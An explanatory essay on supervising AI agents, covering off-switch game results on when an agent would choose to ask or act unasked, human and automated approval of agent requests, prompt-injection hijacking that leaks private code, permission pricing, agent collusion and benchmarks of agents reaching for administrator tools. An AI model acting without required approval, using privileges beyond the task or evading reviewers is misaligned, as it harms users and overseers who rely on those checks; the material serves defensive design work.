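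In an experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent. The calculated schedule of checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The model assumes that the user recognises a wrong result and that redoing the steps repairs it. That may be true of a spreadsheet, but if a step sends a payment or deletes the only copy of a file, a check afterwards comes too late.

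### Whether the agent would choose to ask

Requiring approval is safer if the agent has no reason to get around it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would choose to let a person stop it. A robot is considering an action worth U to its principal. The robot wants what the principal wants but isn't sure what U is. It can act at once and ignore its off switch, turn itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the principal to decide.

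A rational person lets the robot act if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The better of the other two choices is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse, for the same reason that a user never loses by deciding on write access separately for each task when deciding is free. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose an agent thinks that restructuring a program is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 to its principal. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and waiting is worth 1.5. If the agent were certain of the gain, it would learn nothing by waiting, and both choices would be worth 3.

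People make mistakes, and this weakens the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who approves an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), so that mistakes are less common when more is at stake. If β is close to 0 the person is nearly perfect, and if β is very large the person decides almost at random. For the restructured program, the agent would expect:

| Reviewer | Approves if U is 3 | Approves if U is −1 | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once |
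|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| β = 1 | 95% | 27% | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| β = 2 | 82% | 38% | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| β = 3 | 73% | 42% | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In the last row, an agent that shares all the principal's goals would rather not ask. If its beliefs are right, forcing it to ask leaves the principal worse off by 0.11. The principal may still want to force it to ask, because an agent with wrong beliefs or different goals would also claim to know better.

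If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how fast the chance of approval rises with U, and a correction is any decision against the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions depend closely on U. The second is large when the robot is confident and the person often overrules it. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car driving a toddler to preschool should not show the toddler a big off switch.

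*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person isn't fully rational, the agent will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. But an agent that knows too little about what people want can't tell which actions are worth proposing, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the loss from knowing too little grows with the number of options.

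The original result also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an agent has some code for deleting files, which works on either version 1 or version 2 of an operating system. Only the agent knows which version the code suits, and only the user knows which version the computer runs. The four cases are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

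| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks without describing the code, the user should approve only on version 2, and W is 1. If the agent runs code for version 1 without asking and asks only about code for version 2, W is 1.75. So a good agent would sometimes act without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational. If every request stated which version the code was for, the user could approve exactly the right cases, and W would be 2. Fully informative requests therefore remove the agent's reason to act without asking, but Garber and colleagues show that letting the agent communicate only a little can make it ask less often.

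They also point out that the original result holds only if asking loses the agent nothing. With the perfect reviewer in the program example, the agent gains only 0.5 by waiting, so it would stop asking if each question lost it more than that. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might doubt that it would learn what people want.

Current models usually obey a rule requiring them to ask first. *DelegationBench* (2026) gave models from five families a standing policy and a task. The models acted without the required approval in 2 of 600 cases and took a denied action in none of 268. They were less reliable at asking correctly when they lacked permission or necessary information, which lowered their accuracy by 11 to 29 percentage points, depending on the scoring rule. A hijacked agent might ignore the policy, so software outside the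 model should still enforce it.

### How carefully people review requests

The approval rate is a poor guide to q. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. If 99% of the requested actions are good, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of requests and someone who approves everything will approve 100%. A high rate may mean only that most requests are harmless. Measuring q requires observing how reviewers respond to requests known to be bad.

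Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and, in each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, which gives a q of 0.86. They rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With the values used earlier (an H of 200 and a c of 0.2), asking is worth:

| Reviewer | q | Value of asking |
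|---|---|---|
| Tester, early in a session | 0.83 | −0.87 |
| Tester, average | 0.86 | −0.94 |
| Tester, after 50 or more prompts | 0.95 | −1.11 |

All three values are worse than forbidding the action, and the last is also worse than allowing it without asking. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the results to support a change that removes most of the prompts.

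If the prompts themselves caused the decline, each routine prompt takes time to answer and also makes the reviewer less careful later. Sparing a reviewer 50 routine prompts would then lower q from 0.95 to 0.83. With an H of 200, that would reduce the average loss from each later dangerous request by 24, while the time saved on the 50 prompts is worth only 10. In that case, a principal should require the agent to ask about fewer actions than the simple formula suggests. A budget that limits how often an agent may request authority, as Parkinson and colleagues propose, could also reduce the number of prompts.

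People outside the software industry did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), though the requests were less dangerous. Each of the 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. They also rejected about 6% of the actions the task needed, so the assumption that reviewers approve every good action is slightly too generous.

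These participants spent about 8 seconds on each decision, which puts c at about 7 cents if their time is worth $30 an hour. The value of q varied with the action. Most people approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

Asking less often did not make people stricter. For a second group, a model handled eight of the actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The group approved 46.1% of those seven. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When their rules sent them an action that went too far, they approved it 66.8% of the time. The comparison is imperfect, because the third group saw only the actions its rules referred to it and Yan recruited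 some of its members later. But most of the unwanted actions in that group went ahead because someone approved them, and only about a tenth because a rule allowed them automatically.

Some requests give the reviewer little information about what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script can do anything. People seem to pay more attention to broader questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, although some may do so because they want a different plan, not because they think the first one is dangerous.

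### Automated approval

Anthropic has replaced most of the prompts with auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's requests. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan. The agent can read files and edit its own project without review. For most other actions, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the contents of files and websites, which might contain injected instructions. If the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

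In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so q, the share it missed, was 11.0%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Adding human review to auto mode would therefore have lowered q only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

An earlier test by Anthropic shows the tradeoff between the two kinds of mistake. The review has a fast first stage that tends to block and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one blocked.

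| Review | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The last column comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, so the true figure for both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

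To compare the two versions, let r be the share of good actions that the reviewer blocks. The gain from good actions falls from pB to p(1 − r)B. If review costs nothing, the first stage alone is worth 0.77 in the earlier example and both stages together are worth 0.65. If 99.9% of actions are good instead of 99%, the first stage alone is worth 0.90 and both together are worth 0.96. A principal should therefore want a stricter reviewer for an agent that more often proposes something bad. (Blocking a good action usually costs less than these figures assume, because the agent can often find another way to do the job.)

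Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

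Reviewers are also worth testing against attackers, who look for the cases that reviewers miss. Auto mode missed 12% of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic also commissioned prompt injection tests from another company, Trajectory Labs. In those tests, automatic review in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.03% to 5.83%, so nearly a third of the attacks that would have worked without review still did.

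Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment suggests that this review will help little if the requests for it arrive among hundreds of others. It makes more sense when requests are rare and the reviewer has time to study each one.

Better information can also lower q. Many reviewers judge a command by its text, but "make clean" deletes temporary files in one project and could delete all the source code in another, depending on a file it reads. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that saves the state of an isolated workspace, runs the command there and records its effects, including changed files, attempted network connections and whether the command read any passwords. A model then compares these effects with the user's request and either keeps the result or restores the saved state.

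Wu and colleagues tested Caper on tasks in which the user wanted to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems. Caper must be able to reverse a command's effects, so it cuts off outside network access while the command runs. A principal would need another kind of review for emails and payments.

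### Predicting what the user would decide

An automated reviewer can also learn to predict the user's decisions, which removes most of c. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations. Their system predicted each person's decisions from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it answered only if confident. With no earlier decisions from the user, its accuracy was 66.9%, and decisions from one to four queries improved this considerably.

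The system's reported precision was 92.8%, and its recall was 85.2%. If both figures refer to requests the user would permit, the system would grant about 15% of the requests the user would refuse. This q is much lower than the testers', but it measures disagreement with the user, and users make mistakes too. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* reports that, in at least some situations, about 90% of participants shared data that a task didn't need. They also withheld Social Security numbers almost half the time, even for tasks that required them.

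Records of real approvals may be worse to learn from. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work, and should not by itself count as a wish to automate the decision. A system that perfectly imitated Anthropic's testers would also have a q of 0.86. Asking it would be worth −0.74 in the earlier example, even with no cost for asking, so the principal would do better to forbid the action. Past approvals are more useful if the user had few interruptions and enough information at the time, or if someone later checked how the approved actions turned out.

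## Pricing permissions and combinations of permissions

A person or model that reviews requests one at a time can approve three permissions that are each harmless alone but together let an attacker publish a company's private code. The agent in the GitHub attack could read private repositories, read a stranger's text, and post where the stranger would see the result. The attack would have failed if any of the three had been missing. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". Parkinson and colleagues describe it as a property of all the agent's permissions taken together, rather than of any single action.

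### The price of one more permission

Let L(D) be the expected loss from attacks on each task when the agent holds the permitted set D. The marginal price of a permission p is the rise in expected loss, given what the agent already holds:

price(p | D) = L(D with p) − L(D)

Suppose an agent with all three permissions has a one-in-1,000 chance per task of an attack that costs $2,000, while an agent with only two of them is safe from this attack. The prices are then:

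| Permission added | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Marginal price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public bug reports | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Read private code | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Post to a public repository | $0 | $2 | $2 |

Which permission carries the $2 depends on the order. The average over all orders is 67 cents per permission. A principal who used that as a fixed price would charge $1.33 for a harmless pair and then too little for the permission that completes the combination.

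Suppose each permission also makes the agent's work worth $1 more per task. W is then $2 with any two permissions and $1 with all three. A principal who checks each permission by itself will approve all of them and get $1. An auditor who checks each one with the other two in place will find that it costs $2 and brings in only $1. Removing all three would reduce W to $0, so the auditor should remove one and then work out the prices again.

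Duplicate permissions cause the opposite mistake. If the agent can both send emails and post publicly, an attacker can use either channel, so removing only one saves nothing. Each permission looks free to keep when priced separately, even though removing both would save $2.

A principal can't work out a price for every combination of permissions, because the coding assistant's 40 tools alone can be combined in about a trillion ways. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Parkinson and colleagues adopt, avoids this problem by sorting tools by three properties: whether they bring in untrusted input, whether they reach sensitive data, and whether they can communicate externally or change something. The rule forbids an agent from having all three in one session. Software can enforce this, but it doesn't prevent harms that need only two of the properties. For example, an agent that reads a stranger's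 instructions and can delete files could destroy a project without reaching any sensitive data.

### Risk tokens for people

Researchers tried to price access for people long before they tried it for AI agents. In December 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, proposed a price on access to secret documents. *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (Secrecy News, 2004) reported that the panel wanted officials to decide how many secret documents the country could tolerate losing each year, and then to share information more widely until the risk reached that level, because it thought minimising risk was the wrong aim. The number had to be above zero, since every operation carries some risk. Some military users, dissatisfied with the classification system, were already avoiding it. For instance, they treated images from Predator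 drones in Iraq as unclassified and protected them with improvised rules.

One token would stand for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on a screen for one day. Riskier access would cost more tokens. In a passage that The Washington Times (2004) quoted, the panel argued that showing someone a document once on a secure terminal is less risky than handing over a paper copy. But the panel gave no general method for calculating prices.

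Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, proposed one. Under ordinary multi-level security, people may read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as its sensitivity level and covers its subject. Cheng and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no rule with an estimate of expected damage:

risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorised disclosure

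The system allows access if its risk is below a "soft boundary" and refuses it if the risk is above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it deducts any risk above the soft boundary from the reader's personal line of risk credit. The organisation would regularly compare what people achieved with the risk credit they had used, and reward those who achieved the most relative to that amount.

In the paper's illustrative settings, each step up in sensitivity multiplies a document's value by ten. A document at level 6 is then worth 1 million units. If the soft boundary is 100,000 and the hard boundary is 500,000, three readers get different answers:

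| Reader's clearance | Probability of disclosure | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 6 | 5.7% | 57,000 | Free |
| Level 5 | 26.9% | 269,000 | Costs 169,000 |
| Level 4 | Almost 100% | 1,000,000 | Refused |

The ranking is sensible, but the probabilities are hard to believe. With the same settings, even the most trusted person has a 4.7% chance of leaking the least sensitive document. Cheng and colleagues accept that such numbers are guesses, but say that every access policy rests on guesses, most of them hidden.

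Cheng and colleagues' scheme adds up the charges for repeated access, but the price of a document doesn't depend on what the reader has already seen. They recognised that this is a problem, because many harmless items can make up a sensitive collection. They suggested treating each item as having a small chance of belonging to a higher level, so that someone who read them all would pay about as much as for one highly sensitive document. Like charging 67 cents for each of the three permissions, this spreads the loss over the parts. It can give the right total for the whole collection, but it charges too much for a few harmless items.

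*Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) proposes a market in which employees buy and sell the tokens. The organisation would issue only as many as its tolerance for risk allowed, and employees who expected the most benefit from a document would pay the most for tokens to read it. In simulations, the market balanced risk and benefit better than central allocation or ordinary multi-level security. Molloy and colleagues also discuss ways the market could fail, such as employees hoarding tokens or spies buying them with outside money. They argue that the limit on tokens holds even if the risk estimates are inaccurate. The number of tokens does stay limited, but if every document's price in tokens is ten times too low, the expected damage can be ten times what the organisation meant to accept.

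Hospitals have a particular reason to charge for access instead of refusing it, because a refusal can delay treatment. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of eight Norwegian hospitals in which 17% of all access to patient records went through a mechanism meant for exceptions, far too much for anyone to audit.

Role-based access control gives people permissions according to their jobs. Salim and colleagues would also give each person a budget and charge for every task, including those in the person's own role. The basic price is the greatest damage that misuse of the task could do. If each leaked record costs a hospital 2 units, a query that returns up to 10 records costs 20, and one that returns up to 100 costs 200. A task costs a little more through a more powerful role, which gives people a reason to use a limited one. In one example,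 a task costs 10 through a role that contains only that task and 11.5 through a role whose tasks have a combined cost of 25.

People can also buy tasks outside their roles at a multiple of the usual price. If the multiplier is five, an intern in the paper's example spends 35 units of a weekly budget of 200 on one such task. The price can depend on what else the person can do. The multiplier becomes infinite if the purchase would combine two roles that the organisation wants to keep separate, such as requesting payments and approving them.

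Salim and colleagues had not tested their scheme on people, and they expected several difficulties. Staff might avoid opening records they needed for fear of running out of budget later, or rush to spend what was left before it expired. Seeing a price for each access would give them more decisions to make, and a high price might show curious staff which patients were famous. Administrators would have to price every task and predict how often each person would need it. Staff would also have only an indirect reason to save, which was that people who used up their budgets quickly were more likely to be audited.

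### Elastic least privilege

An agent can compare the prices of many possible steps without getting tired, and its budget can refill every minute, so it has no deadline for spending it. In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues therefore proposed a version for AI agents, called elastic least privilege. The owner sets a baseline of permissions that the agent always holds at no charge, and a larger envelope of permissions that it may request. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling that forbids certain operations and combinations at any price.

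The agent gets anything above the baseline on a lease and pays for it by the minute. Software outside the model, called the issuer, grants the credentials and withdraws them when the lease ends, when the agent gives them back, or when the budget runs out. The cost per minute is

cost = s × Σ (h × w)

The weight w is 1 for permission to read, 3 to write and 9 to administer (change settings or decide who may do what). The surcharge h starts at 1, rises with repeated requests and then falls over time. In the paper's example, the longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so the agent can keep permission to write for at most 20 minutes before asking again.

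The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − share of the combination's properties already in the session)

Under the Rule of Two, s is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The issuer refuses any permission that would add the third. A property stays with the session even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it, because any private text the agent has read is still in its context.

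Suppose the coding assistant has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read the repository's bug reports, so the session already contains untrusted input. Before any surcharge, the prices are:

| What the assistant adds | Properties in the session | s | Total weight | Units per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Untrusted input | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reading and writing the code | Untrusted input, outside channel | 3 | 4 | 12 |
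| Reading a private repository as well | All three | – | – | Refused |

The marginal price of writing is 10.5 units per minute: nine for the permission itself and 1.5 because adding it doubles the price of reading. In the paper's example, the assistant first reads the code for six minutes to find the fault. Adding permission to write then brings the total to about 14 units per minute, instead of 12, because the assistant has made a recent request. It finishes the repair in another six minutes and gives both permissions back, having spent 93 units. If it had asked for both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have spent 240.

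If a leak of private code were the only danger, the expected-loss price of writing would be zero here, because the session contains no private data. The scheme still sets a price above zero, and then refuses to grant the third property however useful it would be. The early price may help if someone has failed to label a file as sensitive, since the session is then closer to a leak than the issuer knows. But the refusal can block legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository after reading bug reports there. The owner would then have to approve an exception or arrange for a separate session to receive cleaned-up input.

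### What the budget guarantees

Let e be the total weight of the permissions that the agent holds above its baseline. Over any period of t minutes,

∫ e dt ≤ b + r × t + top-ups

where b is the budget at the start, r is the number of units added per minute, and top-ups are extra units that the owner has approved. The budget can't fall below zero, and the issuer charges at least e units per minute because s and h are never below 1. The agent therefore can't hold more than the budget pays for, whatever it wants or whoever has hijacked it.

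In the paper's example, b is at most 600 and r is 5, so the hourly limit is 900, equivalent to write access to 15 repositories for 20 minutes each. If s is 3 throughout, the limit falls to a third of that. Parkinson and colleagues note that the bound is essentially the one from budget-aware role-based access control, and that any metered budget would provide it, even without multipliers or surcharges.

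The bound limits how much authority the agent holds and for how long, but a hijacked agent can do harm within seconds. In a simulated attack, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository per minute, and the total cost climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute. It gets access to eight repositories before it can't afford a ninth. The issuer then combines the remaining requests into one question to the owner, who sees that an agent meant to be summarising bug reports is asking for 22 private repositories. That should be easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts.

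By then the assistant has had more than enough time to read all eight repositories, and only the ceiling prevents it from publishing them. The ceiling blocks permission to post both while the assistant can read the private code and after the budget has run out and the issuer has withdrawn access. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend putting irreversible actions under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

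All of this depends on the issuer knowing what the agent can do. If a tool server keeps a broad token of its own, the agent may be able to act through it without the issuer charging for that authority. If someone wrongly labels a tool as having no outside channel, the issuer may permit a combination it should refuse. The session properties carry over to an agent's helpers, but they can't carry over to an unrelated agent that receives the first agent's data.

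### Whether an agent would respond to the prices

Parkinson and colleagues describe the prices as signals that administrators define to make some requests harder than others. The prices do not estimate loss. Permission to read has the same weight for a public manual as for a hospital's patient files, although the patient files also raise the multiplier. A user can compare a $20 benefit from write access with $2 in expected losses from attacks, but can't compare it with a price of 10.5 units per minute without first deciding what a unit is worth.

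A planner, the part of the agent that chooses its steps, also has no built-in incentive to save its budget. The wasteful way to fix the build costs 240 units, and the assistant has up to 600. An agent whose only objective is to finish the task loses nothing by asking for everything at once, unless later work will need the rest of the budget. Parkinson and colleagues therefore say that the agent's objective must include an incentive to economise. A developer could subtract the cost from v, but if too much is subtracted, the agent may avoid permissions that the task needs.

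An attacker who hijacks an agent may use high prices to find sensitive data, or use up the budget to stop legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues suggest showing prices only in broad bands, which would reveal less but make it harder for the planner to compare options.

The scheme is untested. The figures for the repair and the attack come from a short simulation with settings chosen to show how the parts work. The proposed experiment would compare four groups of agents: one that sees no prices, one that is instructed to prefer lower privilege, one that sees prices without a budget, and one that sees prices with an enforced budget. If the fourth group did much better than the third, the benefit would come mostly from enforcement.

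The baseline can also change over time. If the agent keeps leasing the same permission, an audit flags it for the owner to consider adding to the baseline, and permissions that go unused become candidates for removal. How often the agent must need a permission to justify adding it depends on the stakes. In the earlier example of write access, the threshold was one task in ten, but it would be one in two if the risk were $10 per task instead of $2. Parkinson and colleagues leave the decision to the owner because frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission, but not that holding it all the time is safe.

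### Authority that arises between agents

A forbidden combination can also form across several agents. Suppose one agent can read private code and post publicly, but takes instructions only from its owner. A second agent can only read strangers' bug reports. While the two are separate, a stranger can't hijack either one into leaking the code. If the second agent gets permission to send messages to the first, it can pass on an instruction injected through a bug report. With the earlier figures, this raises the expected loss from $0 to $2 per task, so the price of the messaging permission is the full $2 per task.

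*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) offers a way to search a company's permissions for such connections. It also covers agents that approve other agents' requests. An approving agent may have no access to sensitive data and still decide who gets it, which a review of its direct permissions could miss.

The theory starts with a tree of the company's departments, teams and resources. The "blast radius" of two actions measures how far apart their resources are:

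d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2k + 1)

Here k is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. F is between 1 and 2 and is larger for more sensitive resources. If both actions concern the same resource, d is 0. Parisel's example company has these values when F is 1.75:

| Smallest unit containing both resources | k | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| One team in Finance | 3 | 0.014 |
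| Finance | 2 | 0.055 |
| Operations, which includes Finance and Engineering | 1 | 0.219 |
| The whole company | 0 | 0.875 |

Each level of the tree changes the distance by a factor of four, while F can at most double it. So a sensitive pair of resources within one department never counts as further apart than an ordinary pair split across two departments.

Next, Parisel asks which agents can influence each other. Agent U "meets" agent V if U can write to something V can read, or if the two can communicate directly. When U and V share a resource, the influence potential Φ(U→V) is the largest blast radius between anything U can write and anything V can read. For direct communication, it is the largest between any action of U and any action of V. The theory draws an arrow from U to V if they meet and

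Φ(U→V) ≥ θ

where θ is a threshold that the company chooses. An agent's effective autonomy is the set of its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. This is a deliberately cautious measure, since being able to influence an agent doesn't mean being able to make it do anything.

A company satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No two actions in any agent's effective autonomy have a blast radius above a second chosen limit, τ.
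- The company has explicitly authorised every arrow.
- No group of agents meets the theory's definition of collusion.

Collusion here means what the permissions make possible, whether or not the agents intend it. It takes three forms. In the first, U can both approve V's access and influence V. In the second, V can influence the agent that approves V's access. In the third, U can influence V, and their effective autonomy extends into two areas that the company wants to keep separate.

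Parisel illustrates the second form with one agent that requests the release of a financial resource and another that decides whether to release it. The requesting agent writes evidence to a queue, and the deciding agent reads it. The deciding agent can also read a deployment policy in Engineering, which gives the pair an influence potential of 0.219. With θ at 0.219 and τ at 0.5, each agent is within its individual limit. The theory still flags the pair because the requester can influence the decision about its own request.

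The formal results about collusion are modest. Proposition 5.7 shows that lowering θ can only add arrows, so it never removes a warning, and that a flagged group remains flagged when more agents join it. The first step, finding the influence potentials, is practical for a large company. With 100 agents and 50 actions each, it requires at most about 25 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly.

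The method has no experimental test yet, and its results depend on a correct map of resources, approvals and separations. The blast radius also doesn't account for what an action does. Reading a database and deleting it have a distance of zero, because both concern the same resource. The company can require separation only between pairs of areas, but a leak may need three properties at once. It could separate private code from public channels, but this would also forbid safe combinations in which no agent reads untrusted text.

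The threshold θ can also hide a real problem. Suppose someone applies least privilege to the deciding agent and removes its access to the deployment policy, which it doesn't need for its decisions. The influence potential falls to 0.055, below θ, so the arrow and the collusion warning disappear. But the requesting agent still writes the evidence that the deciding agent uses. Parisel acknowledges that the theory evaluates collusion only along arrows that reach the threshold. A company using the method should therefore also check who supplies the information that each approving agent relies on, even if that agent's blast radius is small.

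## Tests of least privilege on current agents

Researchers have tested simpler methods than elastic least privilege, mostly on tasks they wrote themselves. These tests provide good evidence of how often agents hold or use authority they don't need, but much less evidence of how much harm follows, and W depends on both.

### Authority that goes unused

Parkinson and colleagues cite a count of GitHub workflows that Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues published in 2022. A workflow is a series of automated steps, such as building and testing a program whenever someone changes its code. Koishybayev and colleagues counted a workflow as over-privileged if it could write to its repository and not just read it. Some workflows have to write, for example to publish a new release. The 99.8% figure is therefore better read as the share of workflows with write access than as the share that could do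 without it.

Much of this access came from a default setting. GitHub originally gave workflows a token that could read and write almost everything in the repository. It has since made read-only access the default for new repositories, but says that many workflows still have full write access they don't need. *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Huang and Lin) compared 18,938 workflows in 2022 and 2024. The share that declared no permissions, and so accepted the default, fell from 84.7% to 74.9%. Only 9.5% set permissions separately for each job. Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) point out in *Granite* that even per-job permissions are imprecise, because all the actions in a job share them.

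These studies measure the size of D. To estimate the effect on W, we would also need to know how often someone misuses the extra access and how much damage that misuse causes.

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether a task needs a permission. It examines the instruction files that programmers leave in a repository for coding agents, which an attacker may have altered. In the paper's example, the user wants to rename a function, and the file tells the agent to upload an archive to a stranger's server first. A language model translates the upload instruction into three permissions: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the server. The agent does the task once with all three permissions, then three more times, each time without a different one. If the renamed function passes its tests both with and without a permission, the task didn't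 need that permission. The method flagged all 314 malicious files in the test and 3 of the 85 harmless ones. Each file took about 44 seconds to check and cost about 22 cents.

This test shows whether the benefit in the formula for the value of a single permission is zero for one task. It doesn't measure the harm the permission could do or show whether the next task will need it. It could also mislead a principal about duplicate programs, because an agent that can complete a task with either one of two programs alone may still fail without both.

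Organisations seldom start from a list of what an agent needs. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey that asked 1,100 IT and security managers to name their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the least common answer. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says this is because it is hard to specify in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt one that has proved useful. Only 49% of the managers said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The others would struggle to estimate how often an agent uses a given permission, which the formula requires.

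### A narrow tool or a broad one

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built ToolPrivBench to measure how often agents use privilege they don't need. Each of its 544 scenarios has a task and six tools, three with lower privilege and three with higher. For example, an agent that has to enrol a student in a biology course can submit an ordinary enrolment or use an administrator's tool that skips every check. Two language models and human reviewers confirmed that each tool was enough on its own, so the agent never needed the higher-privilege ones.

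The lower-privilege tools return a temporary error the first time the agent calls them, such as "service unavailable", and work on a second attempt. The higher-privilege tools work at once. The agent has five turns, and the test counts a failure if it uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all three of the others. The overall rates below combine the paper's results for five types of risk, two of which appear in the other columns:

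| Model | All scenarios | Taking administrator-level access | Affecting more users or resources than asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
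| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

GPT-5.2 failed in 53 scenarios, but chose a higher-privilege tool first in only 5 of them. It had already tried one lower-privilege tool in 13 and two in the other 35. Without any errors, its failure rate might therefore have been about 1% instead of 9.7%. A principal who tests an agent only when every service is working could greatly underestimate how often it will use broad access.

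An agent is sometimes right to turn to a broader tool after an error. Suppose a retry takes time worth k and works with probability s, and the broad tool adds expected harm h. Retrying first is better if s × h > k. If the time is worth 5 cents and a retry works half the time, the agent should retry whenever the broad tool adds more than 10 cents of expected harm. ToolPrivBench measures how often agents use the broad tool, but not the expected harm it adds.

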